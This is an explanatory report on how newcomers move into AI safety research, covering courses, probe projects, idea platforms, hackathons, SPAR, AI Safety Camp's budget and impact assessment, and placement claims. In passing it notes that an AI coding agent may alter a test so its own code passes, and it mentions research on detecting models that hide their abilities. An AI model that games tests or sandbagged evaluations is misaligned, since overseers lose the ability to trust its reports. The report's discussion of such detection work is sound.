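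AI safety also appeals for recruits more strongly than most crowded professions do. A communications professional who replied to Marais compared it with publishing, where everybody knows there are too many applicants and newcomers expect to struggle. The commenter thought the field should stop saying it is short of generalists and say instead that it is short of highly skilled ones.

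## From course to research through project lists, idea platforms and hackathons

Someone who finishes an introductory course has mostly worked on questions that a teacher chose. Research also involves finding a question, deciding how much of it to attempt and working out what an unclear result means. Since 2022, people in AI safety have tried to help newcomers move from courses to research with public lists of projects, a website for research ideas and weekend hackathons.

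### What the courses set

BlueDot Impact says its *Technical AI Safety* course should make people strong candidates for fellowships such as MATS and LASR. *The technical challenge with AI*, the first page of the current syllabus, lists six units. After an introduction, participants spend 3 hours 25 minutes on ways to train safer models. They then learn how models are tested for dangerous abilities, including an hour on the methods of one AI company of their choice. The fourth unit covers interpretability and the fifth covers ways to limit the harm AI can do. Participants don't choose what to work on until the last unit. The syllabus allows 1 hour 50 minutes for this, plus an hour to write a one-page document, and then points them to jobs and fellowships.

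A 30-hour course leaves little time for a research project, and some courses require even less time. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group at MIT, assigns no work outside its weekly meetings.

ARENA's coding curriculum is much closer to research. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) counts 33 exercise sets in five chapters. Students build a small language model from scratch, train agents by reinforcement learning, design tests for models and reproduce published findings. Kaieda works through the sets alone with an AI coding tool and gets stuck mostly on how the code rearranges arrays of numbers.

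The person who writes a course's exercises has already done much of the research work. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the writer first reproduces a paper's main results, often in one intense weekend and with existing code where possible, then divides the work into exercises that each test a single idea. Actual research also includes plenty of work that requires careful execution and contains few new ideas. Causal tracing, a well-known method, was left out of the curriculum partly because it is this kind of work, which students might not find satisfying.

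ARENA's in-person bootcamp spends only one of its five weeks on projects and career planning. Scriven (2026) writes in *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* that 6 of the 26 participants in the summer 2026 round found the programme too short, and several suggested more time for projects. In the week on testing language models, some wanted to know what makes a test strong, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so they were not typical beginners.

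### From an exercise to an open question

Research on linear probes shows how the work changes between a course and independent research. When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

Score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The *x*'s are the activations. The researcher trains the weights *w* and the constant *b* on labelled examples so that, for instance, true statements get positive scores and false ones negative scores.

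ARENA's exercise set on probes takes one or two days. According to *New ARENA material*, students reproduce an Apollo Research study of deception and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which examined how models represent simple true and false statements. Students also learn about a common mistake, in which a probe may detect something that correlates with truth but that the model doesn't use when it answers. *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, an unofficial guide, describes a stronger test, which is to push the activations in the direction the probe has found and see whether the model's answer changes. Students know that these experiments have worked before, so if theirs fails, they have probably made a mistake in the code.

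The next step is to extend somebody else's result. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as mid-sized language models and used much less compute. *High-Stakes Activation Probes on Indonesian* (Wiryadi, 2026), written for BlueDot's January 2026 Project Sprint, tested whether such probes also work in a language absent from their training data.

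Wiryadi had to choose this question and then narrow it to fit into five weeks. He translated existing test conversations into Indonesian instead of collecting new ones, and did not retrain the probes. He used two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, while McKenzie and colleagues had used one with 70 billion.

The probes did only slightly worse in Indonesian. Given a high-stakes conversation and an ordinary one, the first model's probe scored the high-stakes one higher about 90.5% of the time in the original language and 89.6% in Indonesian. For the second model, the figure fell from 89.7% to 88.7%. Wiryadi then looked for patterns in the probes' mistakes using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features people can often interpret. In the first model, some features loosely related to finance and technical infrastructure were more common in the mistakes, but Wiryadi found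 nothing useful in the second.

There is no answer key for interpreting these results. The small drop could mean that the probes work across languages, or that the test was too easy, since translated conversations still describe the same situations and may keep some of the original phrasing. Conversations written by Indonesian speakers would be a harder test. The failed analysis on the second model is also ambiguous. The mistakes may have had nothing in common, or the tool may have missed what they shared.

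Another participant in BlueDot Impact's courses tested whether telling a model that it belongs to a particular company changes how it represents itself internally. Probes seemed to detect the company identity, and someone who hadn't thought to compare them with a simpler method could easily have reported a discovery. But a method that only counted words did just as well, so the participant concluded that the probes were detecting surface features of the text.

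Criticism from other researchers can help catch such problems, but most newcomers can't count on the kind of reply that *How well do truth probes generalise?* received. After it tested Marks and Tegmark's idea on new data, one of the paper's authors replied with results from three model sizes, which suggested that truth probes generalise better in larger models.

Wiryadi's project also leads to an open question. The probes lost 6 to 13% of their performance on conversations more natural than the artificial ones they were trained on, far more than they lost when the text was translated. Wiryadi considers this the more pressing problem. To solve it, a researcher must decide which conversations are realistic, what to change in the training and how much improvement would matter. McKenzie and colleagues raise the even broader question of whether these probes could help detect misaligned AI.

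| | ARENA exercise | Wiryadi's extension | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The exercise writer does it | The newcomer finds a gap in a paper | The researcher judges which gaps matter |
| Scoping | One or two days of set tasks | Five weeks, with existing test data | Often months, with a plan that may change |
| Judging a null result | Usually a mistake in the code | A mistake, a weak test or a real finding | The same, but with less earlier work to compare |
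| Getting criticism | Tests, solutions and sometimes a teacher | Weekly meetings with an expert | Supervisors, reviewers and other researchers |

Even the original paper was a team effort. According to McKenzie and colleagues, four fellows at LASR Labs did the research under one supervisor, with guidance from a second researcher and support from a third.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* is designed for the step that Wiryadi took. Participants extend a paper or improve research code, then publish their work. Another project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), examined a published test of whether models side with whoever tells the story in a moral conflict. BlueDot chose both projects as outstanding, so they show what a newcomer can do in five weeks but probably not what most participants achieve.

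### Hobbhahn's project board

In March 2022, when there were fewer programmes like this, Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, proposed a public noticeboard for projects (*There should be an AI safety project board*, Hobbhahn 2022). He argued that most collaborations came about through private messages and conference conversations, which left newcomers without a way to join. AI Safety Camp ran only once a year and wasn't meant for intense long-term work. Effective Thesis found supervisors for bachelor's and master's students, but perhaps not projects for doctoral students or people in industry.

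Anyone could post a short project description on the board, listing the skills required, the hours per week, any funding and whether the aim was an academic paper. Busy senior researchers could offer their spare ideas and say openly that they had little time to supervise. Hobbhahn lacked the time and web development skills to build the board himself.

Jamie Bernardi, replying on behalf of BlueDot's early course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, called the board a great idea and said the course already had a list of possible final projects. But those projects were meant to help people learn skills and find out whether research suited them, and weren't really cutting-edge research.

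Bernardi guessed that most researchers had more ideas than they could pursue, and gave three possible reasons why they didn't publish them. They might not have written the ideas down in a form others could use, or there might be no obvious place to post them. A project might also require so much knowledge of earlier work that the person with the idea would have to work hard to get someone else started. On a public board, researchers also couldn't choose who took up their ideas. AI Safety Camp and a summer fellowship in Cambridge handled selection and management for this reason.

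He also said he knew of no public list of ideas in nuclear fusion, where universities and conferences coordinate projects privately. He thought other fields might be badly coordinated or have less money for people working outside institutions.

Hobbhahn added that researchers might fear someone else publishing their idea first, and that the board might not attract the right people. He still thought it was worth trying. A board would directly solve only one of Bernardi's three problems, the lack of a place to post. It might encourage people to write their ideas down, but it wouldn't give them time to explain those ideas.

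### AI Safety Ideas

In a reply to the same post, Esben Kran of Apart Research said his organisation was already building something similar. He believed the field lacked a platform more than a culture of sharing. As evidence, he mentioned a competition run by the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, in which people had readily shared many ideas. However, the competition offered rewards, and it did not show that anyone would carry out the ideas.

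Apart began with a spreadsheet and then built AI Safety Ideas, a website modelled on Product Hunt, where people post new products for others to discuss and vote on. By autumn 2022, an early version was open to everyone. Users could browse research ideas that Apart had taken from public sources such as forum posts, or add their own. Apart hoped this would help people compare research directions more systematically than by going by votes on forum posts.

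The site was also meant for people who had finished a part-time course but couldn't spend three months in London or Berkeley because of a job, a degree, visa problems, a lack of money or a rejection. They could choose an idea and work on it in their own time. Most of the features that would make the site a place to do research, rather than a list of ideas, were still to come. Over the following six months, Apart planned to add ways for users to find collaborators and mentors, record positive and negative results, and earn bounties for testing a hypothesis. Reviewed results would eventually have permanent identifiers, like academic papers.

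Apart foresaw several problems. The site might not attract enough users, and it might lead people to work on other people's ideas instead of developing their own. Someone with little understanding of the risks might also discover a way to make AI more capable and publish it carelessly.

A newcomer objected that the ideas on the site closely followed what the AI safety community already believed. Most were based on the assumption that the main danger would come from AI with general, human-level abilities, although narrower systems could also be very dangerous. They also dealt much more with making an AI system serve its user than with conflicts between groups that each have AI. The newcomer worried that this would discourage people from contributing anything different. Kran agreed that the site favoured existing directions and hoped that later versions would help people explore new ones.

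The bias was hard to avoid, because Apart had filled the site largely with ideas from the community's own forums. An established direction also has advantages for a beginner, who can extend existing papers and find people able to judge the result. But a site meant to set priorities for a whole field needs ideas from outside that field, and a voting system could make popular directions even more popular.

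The fate of AI Safety Ideas isn't entirely clear. *Explore the AI Safety Ideas Platform*, an entry on a site that lists opportunities, still described it as a public Apart tool in July 2025. There seem to be no public figures on how many people used it or finished a project. Apart's account of its work in November 2025 doesn't mention the platform. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, a later forum post, proposes a live database of research questions that tracks progress on each. The proposal suggests AI Safety Ideas never became the place people go for such information, though one post is weak evidence.

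### Apart's hackathons

Apart Research now recruits mainly through its weekend hackathons, where judges score each team's report. The best teams can continue in the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks developing their idea into a research proposal. Some then join the Fellowship, where they spend four to six months working towards a paper on the idea they brought from the hackathon. Apart also runs Partnered Fellowships, in which another organisation sets the research agenda and provides mentors.

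Newcomers using the idea website had to start alone and continue without a deadline. A hackathon gives them teammates, a deadline and some kind of judgement on the result. It also lets Apart see what people can do before offering them more support.

The following figures come from *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025), Apart's own appeal for donations, and cover the period up to November 2025.

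| Stage | Length | Apart's own figures | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | A weekend | Over 5,000 participants and 485 reports at 45 events | About $40 |
| Studio | 4–6 weeks | 45 participants since December 2024 | About $1,000 |
| Fellowship | 4–6 months | 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers | About $5,000 |

Apart also reports 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, but has no comparison group to show how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway.

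Most participants probably didn't submit a report. If the average team had four members, 485 reports would account for 1,940 people, or under 40% of the 5,000. A few projects were very successful, though. One paper that began at Apart, on manipulative design in chatbots, received an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, which only a small share of papers get. Apart says that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have used another of its papers, on detecting models that hide their abilities.

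*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, a local organiser's account, describes a hackathon with sites in 17 cities, where teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. In Bogotá, 179 people applied, 33 came on the first day and 25 submitted reports. Most had never done AI safety research. Of 13 who answered a survey beforehand, 9 had at most taken a course or read about the subject.

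The 25 people produced 11 of the event's 216 reports. Four of the 11 scored in the top tenth, where about one would be expected by chance, and six scored in the top fifth. As far as the organiser knows, Bogotá was the only site with expert mentors throughout the weekend. Mentoring may have helped a lot, but the teams could also have been stronger from the start, and the other sites differed in many ways. The organiser is looking for funding to do this work full-time.

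The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per person, excluding the organiser's unpaid time and the judging and prizes, which Apart paid for. Afterwards, many participants wanted to keep working, but the organiser had a full-time job and could help them only in the evenings and at weekends.

Apart has a similar problem on a larger scale. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, it warned that its work would lose momentum in June 2025 without immediate funding. It survived, but in November it had about four full-time staff and said it couldn't support all the qualified people who applied. Doubling or tripling the number of participants in a hackathon would cost only slightly more, but extra places in the Studio and Fellowship require more staff. Bigger hackathons alone would therefore mostly increase the number of people who do one weekend project and then have nowhere to continue.

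### Public research agendas

Finding a topic is easier now than when Hobbhahn proposed his board. In early 2025, Anthropic published a list of research directions it recommended to others, and Coefficient Giving described the kinds of technical projects it wanted to fund. Britain's AI Security Institute has published its research agenda and a set of problems it funds outside researchers to work on. *AISafety.com* collects lists of projects, courses and funders. Many papers, including the one by McKenzie and colleagues, end with questions for future work.

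These agendas show what a company would like to know or a funder might pay for, but their entries are usually broad topics, and a newcomer needs a specific project. For instance, Coefficient Giving's list includes monitoring models through their activations, the subject of Wiryadi's study. One team working in this area wrote narrower questions, such as when probes fail on new kinds of data and whether mixing the training data helps. The team still expected that it might have to narrow its plan again after exploring the options.

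Agendas also go out of date. Scriven writes that methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months, which is why ARENA keeps revising its exercises. A public list needs regular revision too, or a beginner may spend weeks on a question that someone has already answered, or that no longer matters because the models have changed.

### Time, feedback and references

An idea such as "test these probes in Indonesian" takes a minute to write down. To carry it out, a newcomer has to know how to extract activations, which layer of the model to use, which test data are reliable and how large a drop in performance would be worrying. The person who had the idea may know all this, but explaining it takes time.

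Suppose a researcher spends four hours posting 20 ideas. If newcomers take up five of them, and each project needs an hour of advice a week for 20 weeks, the researcher has to find another 100 hours. Employers describe the same shortage of supervision. If the researcher offers no advice, posting the ideas still takes only four hours, but most beginners will have trouble finishing the projects.

Group supervision can reduce the expert time spent on each participant. In BlueDot's sprint, one expert meets about eight people for an hour a week over five weeks, so the meetings take less than 40 minutes per participant in total. This is probably enough for some projects because participants build on published papers, which already contain a method and a result to compare with. It would be much less useful to someone with a completely new question.

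Computing power seems to be a smaller obstacle at this stage. BlueDot Impact has given 77 grants totaling a little over $50,000, or about $650 each, mostly for computing and access to models. AI tools have also made it easier to write the code. *New ARENA material* now generally recommends using them to get through the exercises faster, but warns that an AI agent may alter a test so that its own code passes. A beginner who can't judge the result may not notice the change.

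A finished project also doesn't provide a reference. It shows employers what someone produced, but not how much help the person had or how they responded when an experiment failed. Hackathons can sometimes provide this evidence if an employer is directly involved. METR, for example, had participants at Apart's events create tasks for testing AI models, and looked for people to hire at the same time. At an ordinary hackathon, the judges see only a short report at the end of a weekend.

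Lists of ideas are therefore most useful to people who already have the other things they need. A doctoral student with a good supervisor may only be missing a topic, and an experienced researcher from another field may be able to scope a project without much help. Course graduates who have never run an experiment gain less. They would benefit more from a few small projects with starting code, a known result to check against and someone who has agreed to comment on the outcome. Each reviewer can take only so many people, so even an open project board that promised feedback would soon have to select its users.

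## Volunteer placements and other supervised ways in

People who can't get into a full-time fellowship, or can't leave a job for one, can still find somebody to supervise their work. The options range from fixing bugs in open-source software to a two-year residency. Most options open to beginners are part-time and unpaid.

### The main options

Volunteering is the least structured route. A person offers to help a research group or organisation and agrees on the work with whoever accepts, as Marais did when she redesigned two websites. Open-source projects are easier to join because the code is public. For example, anyone can propose a change to Inspect, the software that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes for testing models. Maintainers check each change, but they aren't obliged to teach the contributor. Volunteers mostly work for non-profits, partly because American labour law generally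 requires companies to pay people who do productive work for them.

SPAR, which the non-profit Kairos runs, offers more regular supervision. Mentors propose a three-month project, write their own application questions and choose whom to take. SPAR usually wants mentors to have at least the experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Mentors supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week, and mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week and hand in regular written reports. Funding of up to $30,000 per project is available by application for computing and other research costs. Mentees received no pay in 2025, when SPAR's *Mentor* listing called it a "volunteer research program". SPAR doesn't ask mentees for research experience, and many have none.

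SPAR has become much bigger and probably harder to enter. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects. Kairos (2026) reports that the latest round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and that it expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application is one person, the acceptance rate would be roughly 9%, lower than even the 13% for people who applied to only one or two projects in autumn 2025. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weak. Competition also varies a lot between projects in the same round. In autumn 2025, the most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five.

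Residencies are longer, and the best-documented one, the MATS Residency, is for people who already do research. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. Its Bridge track is for experienced researchers from other fields, Anchor is a two-year staff position, and Incubation is for people starting a research agenda or an organisation. Kairos also runs the Generator Residency with the research centre Constellation, for people who want to do operations, events and similar work.

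Internships at AI companies are generally full-time, paid and meant for students, often doctoral students. Research institutes tend to offer short fellowships instead. For example, the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, is full-time and in person. The application has three parts, and sponsorship is available for three-month visas.

Blank cells in the table mark missing figures.

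| Way in | Selection | Time | Pay | Supervision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering for a group | Private agreement | Negotiable | None | Depends on the host | Whatever the host needs |
| Open-source project | None to start; maintainers review each change | Any | Usually none | Comments on the code | Public code |
| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | Project leads choose their teams | 10 hours a week for 3 months | None | Weekly meetings with the lead | A paper, tool, report or campaign |
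| SPAR, 2026 | Mentors choose | 5–20 hours a week for 3 months | None in 2025 | Mentor gives 2–10 hours a week | Written reports, often a paper |
| MATS Residency, 2027 | Application, then an interview or paid work test | 6–24 months | | Research support, high independence | A substantial body of work |
| Internship or short institute fellowship | Staff choose; three parts at GovAI | Usually about 3 months, full-time | Usually paid | Usually a staff researcher | A project or paper |

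The shortage of supervisors affects these programmes too. Mentoring 130 SPAR projects for 2 to 10 hours a week each over 13 weeks would take 3,400 to 16,900 hours, or about two to nine years of one person's full-time work. But many mentors can be doctoral students or former fellows, who are less scarce than the senior staff whose time employers want to protect. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to help the less experienced mentors.

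### How AI Safety Camp works

AI Safety Camp lets people with fairly little research experience lead a team. For the 2026 edition, it accepted leads who were a year into a doctorate, had finished a programme such as MATS or an earlier camp, or had done a research internship at an AI safety organisation, though other experience could also count. Leads could use somebody else's idea if they cited it and understood why it was worth pursuing. The camp also takes projects that try to slow or stop AI development. Leads of these projects need experience overseeing that kind of work or a solid plan to recruit people who have it.

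AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* page listed 27 public projects and asked everyone to work 10 hours a week and attend weekly meetings. Every project lead who applied by the September deadline got at least one call with an organiser, then had until 19 October to improve the proposal before the organisers judged it. Newcomers then applied to particular projects, and the leads picked their teams before work began in January.

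AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* calls feedback on proposals the biggest bottleneck because it takes so much staff time. Once a project starts, though, its lead supervises it. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* saw this as the point of the format, since it can work without established mentors. But a lead may be only slightly more experienced than the team, and employers may not know the lead well enough to trust a recommendation.

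The camp seems easier to enter than SPAR or MATS. Its 10th edition, in 2025, received 405 applications for 32 projects. The year before, 130 people joined 26 projects, an average of five per project. With teams of the same size, the 10th edition would have had 160 places, enough for about 40% of applicants if each applied once.

According to AI Safety Camp (2025), that edition led to published papers, community resources, follow-up grants and some full-time jobs. Marcel Mir, who took part in the 9th edition, had just finished a master's in technology law. His team designed a way for AI developers to disclose their training data under European law and submitted it to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. A year later he was about to start a job at a policy organisation in Brussels. Tristan Williams led a project at the camp although he thought he lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR.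 Both wrote on the camp's fundraising page, where satisfied participants are most likely to comment.

Chris Leong, who took part in AI Safety Camp in 2020 and later led a team, valued the camp but wanted it to reject more projects. Leong thought newcomers couldn't be expected to judge which research directions were worthwhile. Linda Linsefors, one of the organisers, replied that every project already needed a plausible account of how it would reduce risk. The camp has since moved towards Leong's view. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen promises a more rigorous check of each proposal's research assumptions.

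### The camp's budget

AI Safety Camp can run on little money. Its minimal budget for the 10th edition was $58,000, which covered two organisers for four months but no time to support teams during their projects. The fuller budget was $313,000, including $185,000 for participants' stipends. The camp raised about $103,000.

For the 11th edition, the organisers offered donors four funding levels. With $15,000 they would help 10 projects informally, and with $40,000 they would run a proper camp with 25. With $70,000 they would add a third organiser and take 35 projects. They would need $300,000 to take 40 projects and pay stipends to everybody who wanted one. The edition opened with 27 public projects and no money for stipends.

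Participants' terms have worsened as a result. The 2024 edition of AI Safety Camp asked for at least 5 hours a week and could pay $1,500 to each team lead and $1,000 to each other team member who wanted it, or about $15 an hour for a member working 5 hours a week over 13 weeks. The 2026 edition asked for at least 10 hours a week and paid nothing. The organisers had also worked unpaid in 2024, after they froze the salary money they had from the collapsed cryptocurrency company FTX.

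Basic costs for the 12th edition are $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. In late January 2026, its crowdfunding page showed no donations with 41 days left, although another funder had offered to match up to $90,000. Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Both organisations offer part-time research to newcomers, and the difference in funding is large, though the amounts aren't directly comparable because Kairos runs several programmes and workshops besides SPAR.

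It is unclear why large funders have held back. One commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that they had a good reason, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, made a small donation but disliked the projects that aim to stop or pause AI. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates those projects, replied that the camp hosted about five of them a year and roughly five times as many others. Another commenter liked the variety of projects but had heard the complaint that the camp's scope was too broad, and suggested letting donors fund only certain types of project. AI Safety Camp's *Funding case* records the organisers' objections that this could cause internal conflict and that they spend more than half their time on communication and logistics for everyone.

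### The external assessment

While it was short of money, the camp commissioned an outside evaluation and published the result. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* appeared in January 2024. It treats the output of a research field as a product of four things:

Field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation

Effort is how hard people work, and allocation is how well the field matches them to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, and a short part-time camp probably doesn't change the other three factors for long. Arb therefore tried to count the researchers who would not have joined the field without the camp.

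It surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. To reduce the bias from who chose to reply, it also looked up the careers of all 101 people it studied from the 4th to 6th editions. These editions were held online, and long enough ago for participants to have published since.

Twenty-one of the 101 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, excluding their camp project and its follow-ups. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Arb estimated with 70% confidence that the rate for future camps would be 5 to 10%. Even if Arb classified all 101 people correctly, a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 to 15%.

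In the survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't respond, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%.

The cost calculation assumes 100 participants a year:

Cost per new researcher = annual budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers)

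If 10% of participants become researchers, a camp with a $60,000 budget costs $6,000 per new researcher. With a $300,000 budget and a 5% rate, the cost is $60,000. Arb's main range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from pairing the smaller budget with the 5% rate and the larger budget with the 10% rate. This would make sense if paying for stipends and more staff doubled the share of participants who become researchers, but Arb had no evidence on that.

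Arb warns that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so someone who begins publishing afterwards "may not have needed AISC". Excluding people with research experience doesn't solve this, because a determined beginner might also have joined the field another way. If half of the 8 would have joined anyway, the rate falls to about 4% and the possible cost rises to between $15,000 and $75,000. The method could also miss people, such as an experienced machine-learning researcher who switched subjects because of the camp, or someone who went into policy or engineering and never published.

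Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclose that Arb's directors attended the camp and have friends among the people involved. The camp also lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of it, and the assessment's example of a typical researcher the camp produced is an Arb co-founder. These ties are a substantial conflict of interest, but Arb published its raw counts and least flattering estimates, so readers can redo the calculation. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be on their way into the field already and was surprised to find clear exceptions.

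The budget also leaves out the participants' work. At the current 10 hours a week, 100 people would work about 13,000 hours in three months. If 5 to 10 of them become researchers because of the camp, that is 1,300 to 2,600 mostly unpaid hours for each new researcher. The other participants may still learn something useful, and some of the projects are valuable, but the camp looks cheap to donors partly because participants do much of the work for little or no pay.

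Arb tentatively concluded that creating a new researcher this way was slightly more valuable than funding a typical research project. This conclusion depends on whether the field is short of researchers, which Arb left open. Employers have since described a shortage of people who can supervise, and the camp's organisers wrote in 2025 that the bottlenecks had shifted to salary funding and management. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the camp brings some people into the field than that the field needs more people at this stage.

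### Whether to work for free

The best argument for volunteer placements is that they produce evidence employers trust. Someone at the organisation sees how the volunteer handles vague instructions and mistakes, and can later describe this to others. The host doesn't commit to a salary and can end the arrangement easily. Ariel Gil's organisation, AI Standards Lab, began as a camp project. He guesses that without the camp he would have started working full-time in the field at least a year later. He also argues that volunteer work suits risky new ideas because teams can get funding more easily once they have initial results.

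In Arb's survey, 14 of 20 former camp participants had mentioned their camp work when applying for later positions, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs. The mentions are weak evidence that the camp helped, because most people list recent relevant work whether or not it impresses employers. SPAR reports that many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them, but gives no number.

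Supervisors also see less of a person's work in a part-time placement. Ten hours a week for 13 weeks is 130 hours, a little over three weeks of full-time work. The employers MATS interviewed often found even three full-time months too short to tell whether someone could work independently. A reference from a short placement may help by showing that a person is reliable and pleasant to work with, but it can't show much about their research taste.

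Hosting a volunteer is low-risk but can take a lot of a senior researcher's time. Suppose a volunteer works 10 hours a week for 13 weeks and needs 2 hours of a senior researcher's time each week, plus 10 hours at the start to learn the project. The host gets 130 hours of work for 36 hours of supervision, so it gains only if one senior hour is worth less than about 3.6 volunteer hours. That may well be true for an experiment that any competent person could run. The host loses time if the senior researcher could do the work with an AI agent in an afternoon, although it may still accept the volunteer to train or assess a future employee.

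This may be why offering to work for free doesn't always help. One of the experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 offered to volunteer and still met high barriers. The reasons in this single case could have been particular to that person, but an organisation short of supervisors has much the same reason to turn down an unpaid beginner as a paid one. It may also have confidential work it can't share with an occasional helper.

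Unpaid work also favours people with savings or a partner's income. Many people with a full-time job can find ten hours a week, but this is much harder for someone who has two jobs or looks after children. A small stipend only partly solves this. The camp hoped to pay team members $1,000 in its 11th edition, which would have come to less than $8 an hour. If money was limited, the organisers planned to pay project leads first, then team members in low-income countries, where the same amount goes further. Leong found that a stipend reduced money worries and made it easier to concentrate on the project.

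There seem to be no published results from a volunteer placement scheme in AI safety, in which a coordinator matches newcomers with organisations and tracks what happens to them. A reader of the 2026 interviews suggested more ways for employers and applicants to test their fit with little commitment, but didn't describe a scheme. AI Safety Camp and SPAR come closest, but their participants mostly join a temporary project instead of an organisation's regular work. A trial of such a scheme would need to record supervisors' hours as well as volunteers' later jobs, or placements could easily seem to take no staff time.

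### Grants for changing career

A grant can pay someone to study or do research without an employer. The Long-Term Future Fund has been an important source. Using the fund's database, Arb found that grants mentioning "upskilling" averaged $53,000 a year, compared with about $80,000 for a year of a researcher's work. The fund is now closing, and its parent organisation, EA Funds, is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. BlueDot also offers career-change grants of $20,000 to $200,000.

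No one seems to have published success rates for career-change grants specifically, so someone deciding whether to leave a job can't easily estimate their chance of getting one. Three of the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 had received such a grant or a paid fellowship, but the 18 weren't a random sample. One person who had made the move called the grants opaque and hard to navigate from outside.

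A grant covers living expenses, which are harder to meet while volunteering, but it doesn't provide a supervisor, colleagues or a reference. Toon, the would-be researcher in Leong's interviews, wanted a way to pay his bills and an hour or two of guidance a week. A grant would have paid the bills, and SPAR might have provided the guidance. Combining the two seems more promising than either alone, although nobody has compared them.

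Grants are also expensive per person. If the 12th camp had 130 participants, its basic costs would be under $1,000 per participant, so the average year-long upskilling grant would pay for about 55 places. But a place at the camp involves 130 hours of part-time work, while the grant supports a person for a year. A funder might reasonably use the camp to find out who is likely to do well, then give grants to a few of them. Arb also regards programmes at different career stages as complementary.

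### One assessment for many employers

The Presidential Management Fellowship, which the US government ended in 2025, dealt with several of these problems. Graduates who passed its single assessment could approach any federal agency without working for free to prove themselves or guessing what each agency wanted. They still had to find an agency with an opening, so passing didn't guarantee the fellowship's two years of paid work.

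This worked because the agencies all belonged to one employer, the government, which could run and pay for a single assessment and tell every agency to recognise the result. In AI safety, nobody can require Anthropic, a small non-profit and a British government institute to accept the same test. They may not want the same people either. Even the mentors within MATS look for different technical skills, and a general test of reasoning and writing would be a poor measure of those.

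The two paid years would be harder to copy than the test. They gave fellows time to improve while agencies assessed them, but they also required managers and salaries. AI safety employers that can't supervise a junior for three months couldn't do it for two years, even if the candidate had passed an exam.

A less ambitious version might work. MATS already lets one application reach many mentors. Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database in which programmes and employers share information about participants and applicants who consent. Candidates can see their profiles, add to them or leave the database. Kairos hopes that research programmes will eventually use it for a unified application, which could save newcomers from filling in similar forms. But each employer would still decide what the information was worth, whereas a pass in the federal scheme counted at every agency. A bad early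 assessment could also hurt someone's chances at other programmes.

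## Whether training programmes change careers, by follow-up of participants

AI safety programmes often report that most of their alumni now work in the field. None of the main programmes has published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, so these figures can't show how many alumni would have found such work anyway.

### The placement claims

The programmes count different people at different times. Blank cells in the table mark missing figures.

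| Programme | Claim about alumni | Number counted | Time of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | 61% work full-time on AI safety | Cohort of 36 | About 5 months after |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | | |
| Talos, a European policy fellowship | 70% placed | 58 of 83 | |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% get "impactful roles" | | Within 6 months |

The MATS figure comes from *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. Another 22% of that cohort were doing some work related to safety. These fellows had been selected twice, first for MATS and then for the extension, so they probably did better than MATS fellows in general. A third were doing independent research, which can mean living on a short grant, so "working on AI safety" doesn't always mean having a job.

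Thomas-Walters (2026) collected the other three claims in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. LASR Labs gives its 90% only in recruitment posts, and Talos gives its 70% only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or state how many graduates it counted. It would be remarkable if a quarter of everyone who finished a 30-hour course got such a role, but less so if the quarter included only survey respondents, because people with good news are more likely to answer. MATS and ARENA publish full reports, which give more modest figures and discuss their limits.

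Placement figures from different programmes also overlap. Someone who takes a BlueDot course, attends ARENA and then joins MATS can count as a success for all three, though the field gains at most one researcher.

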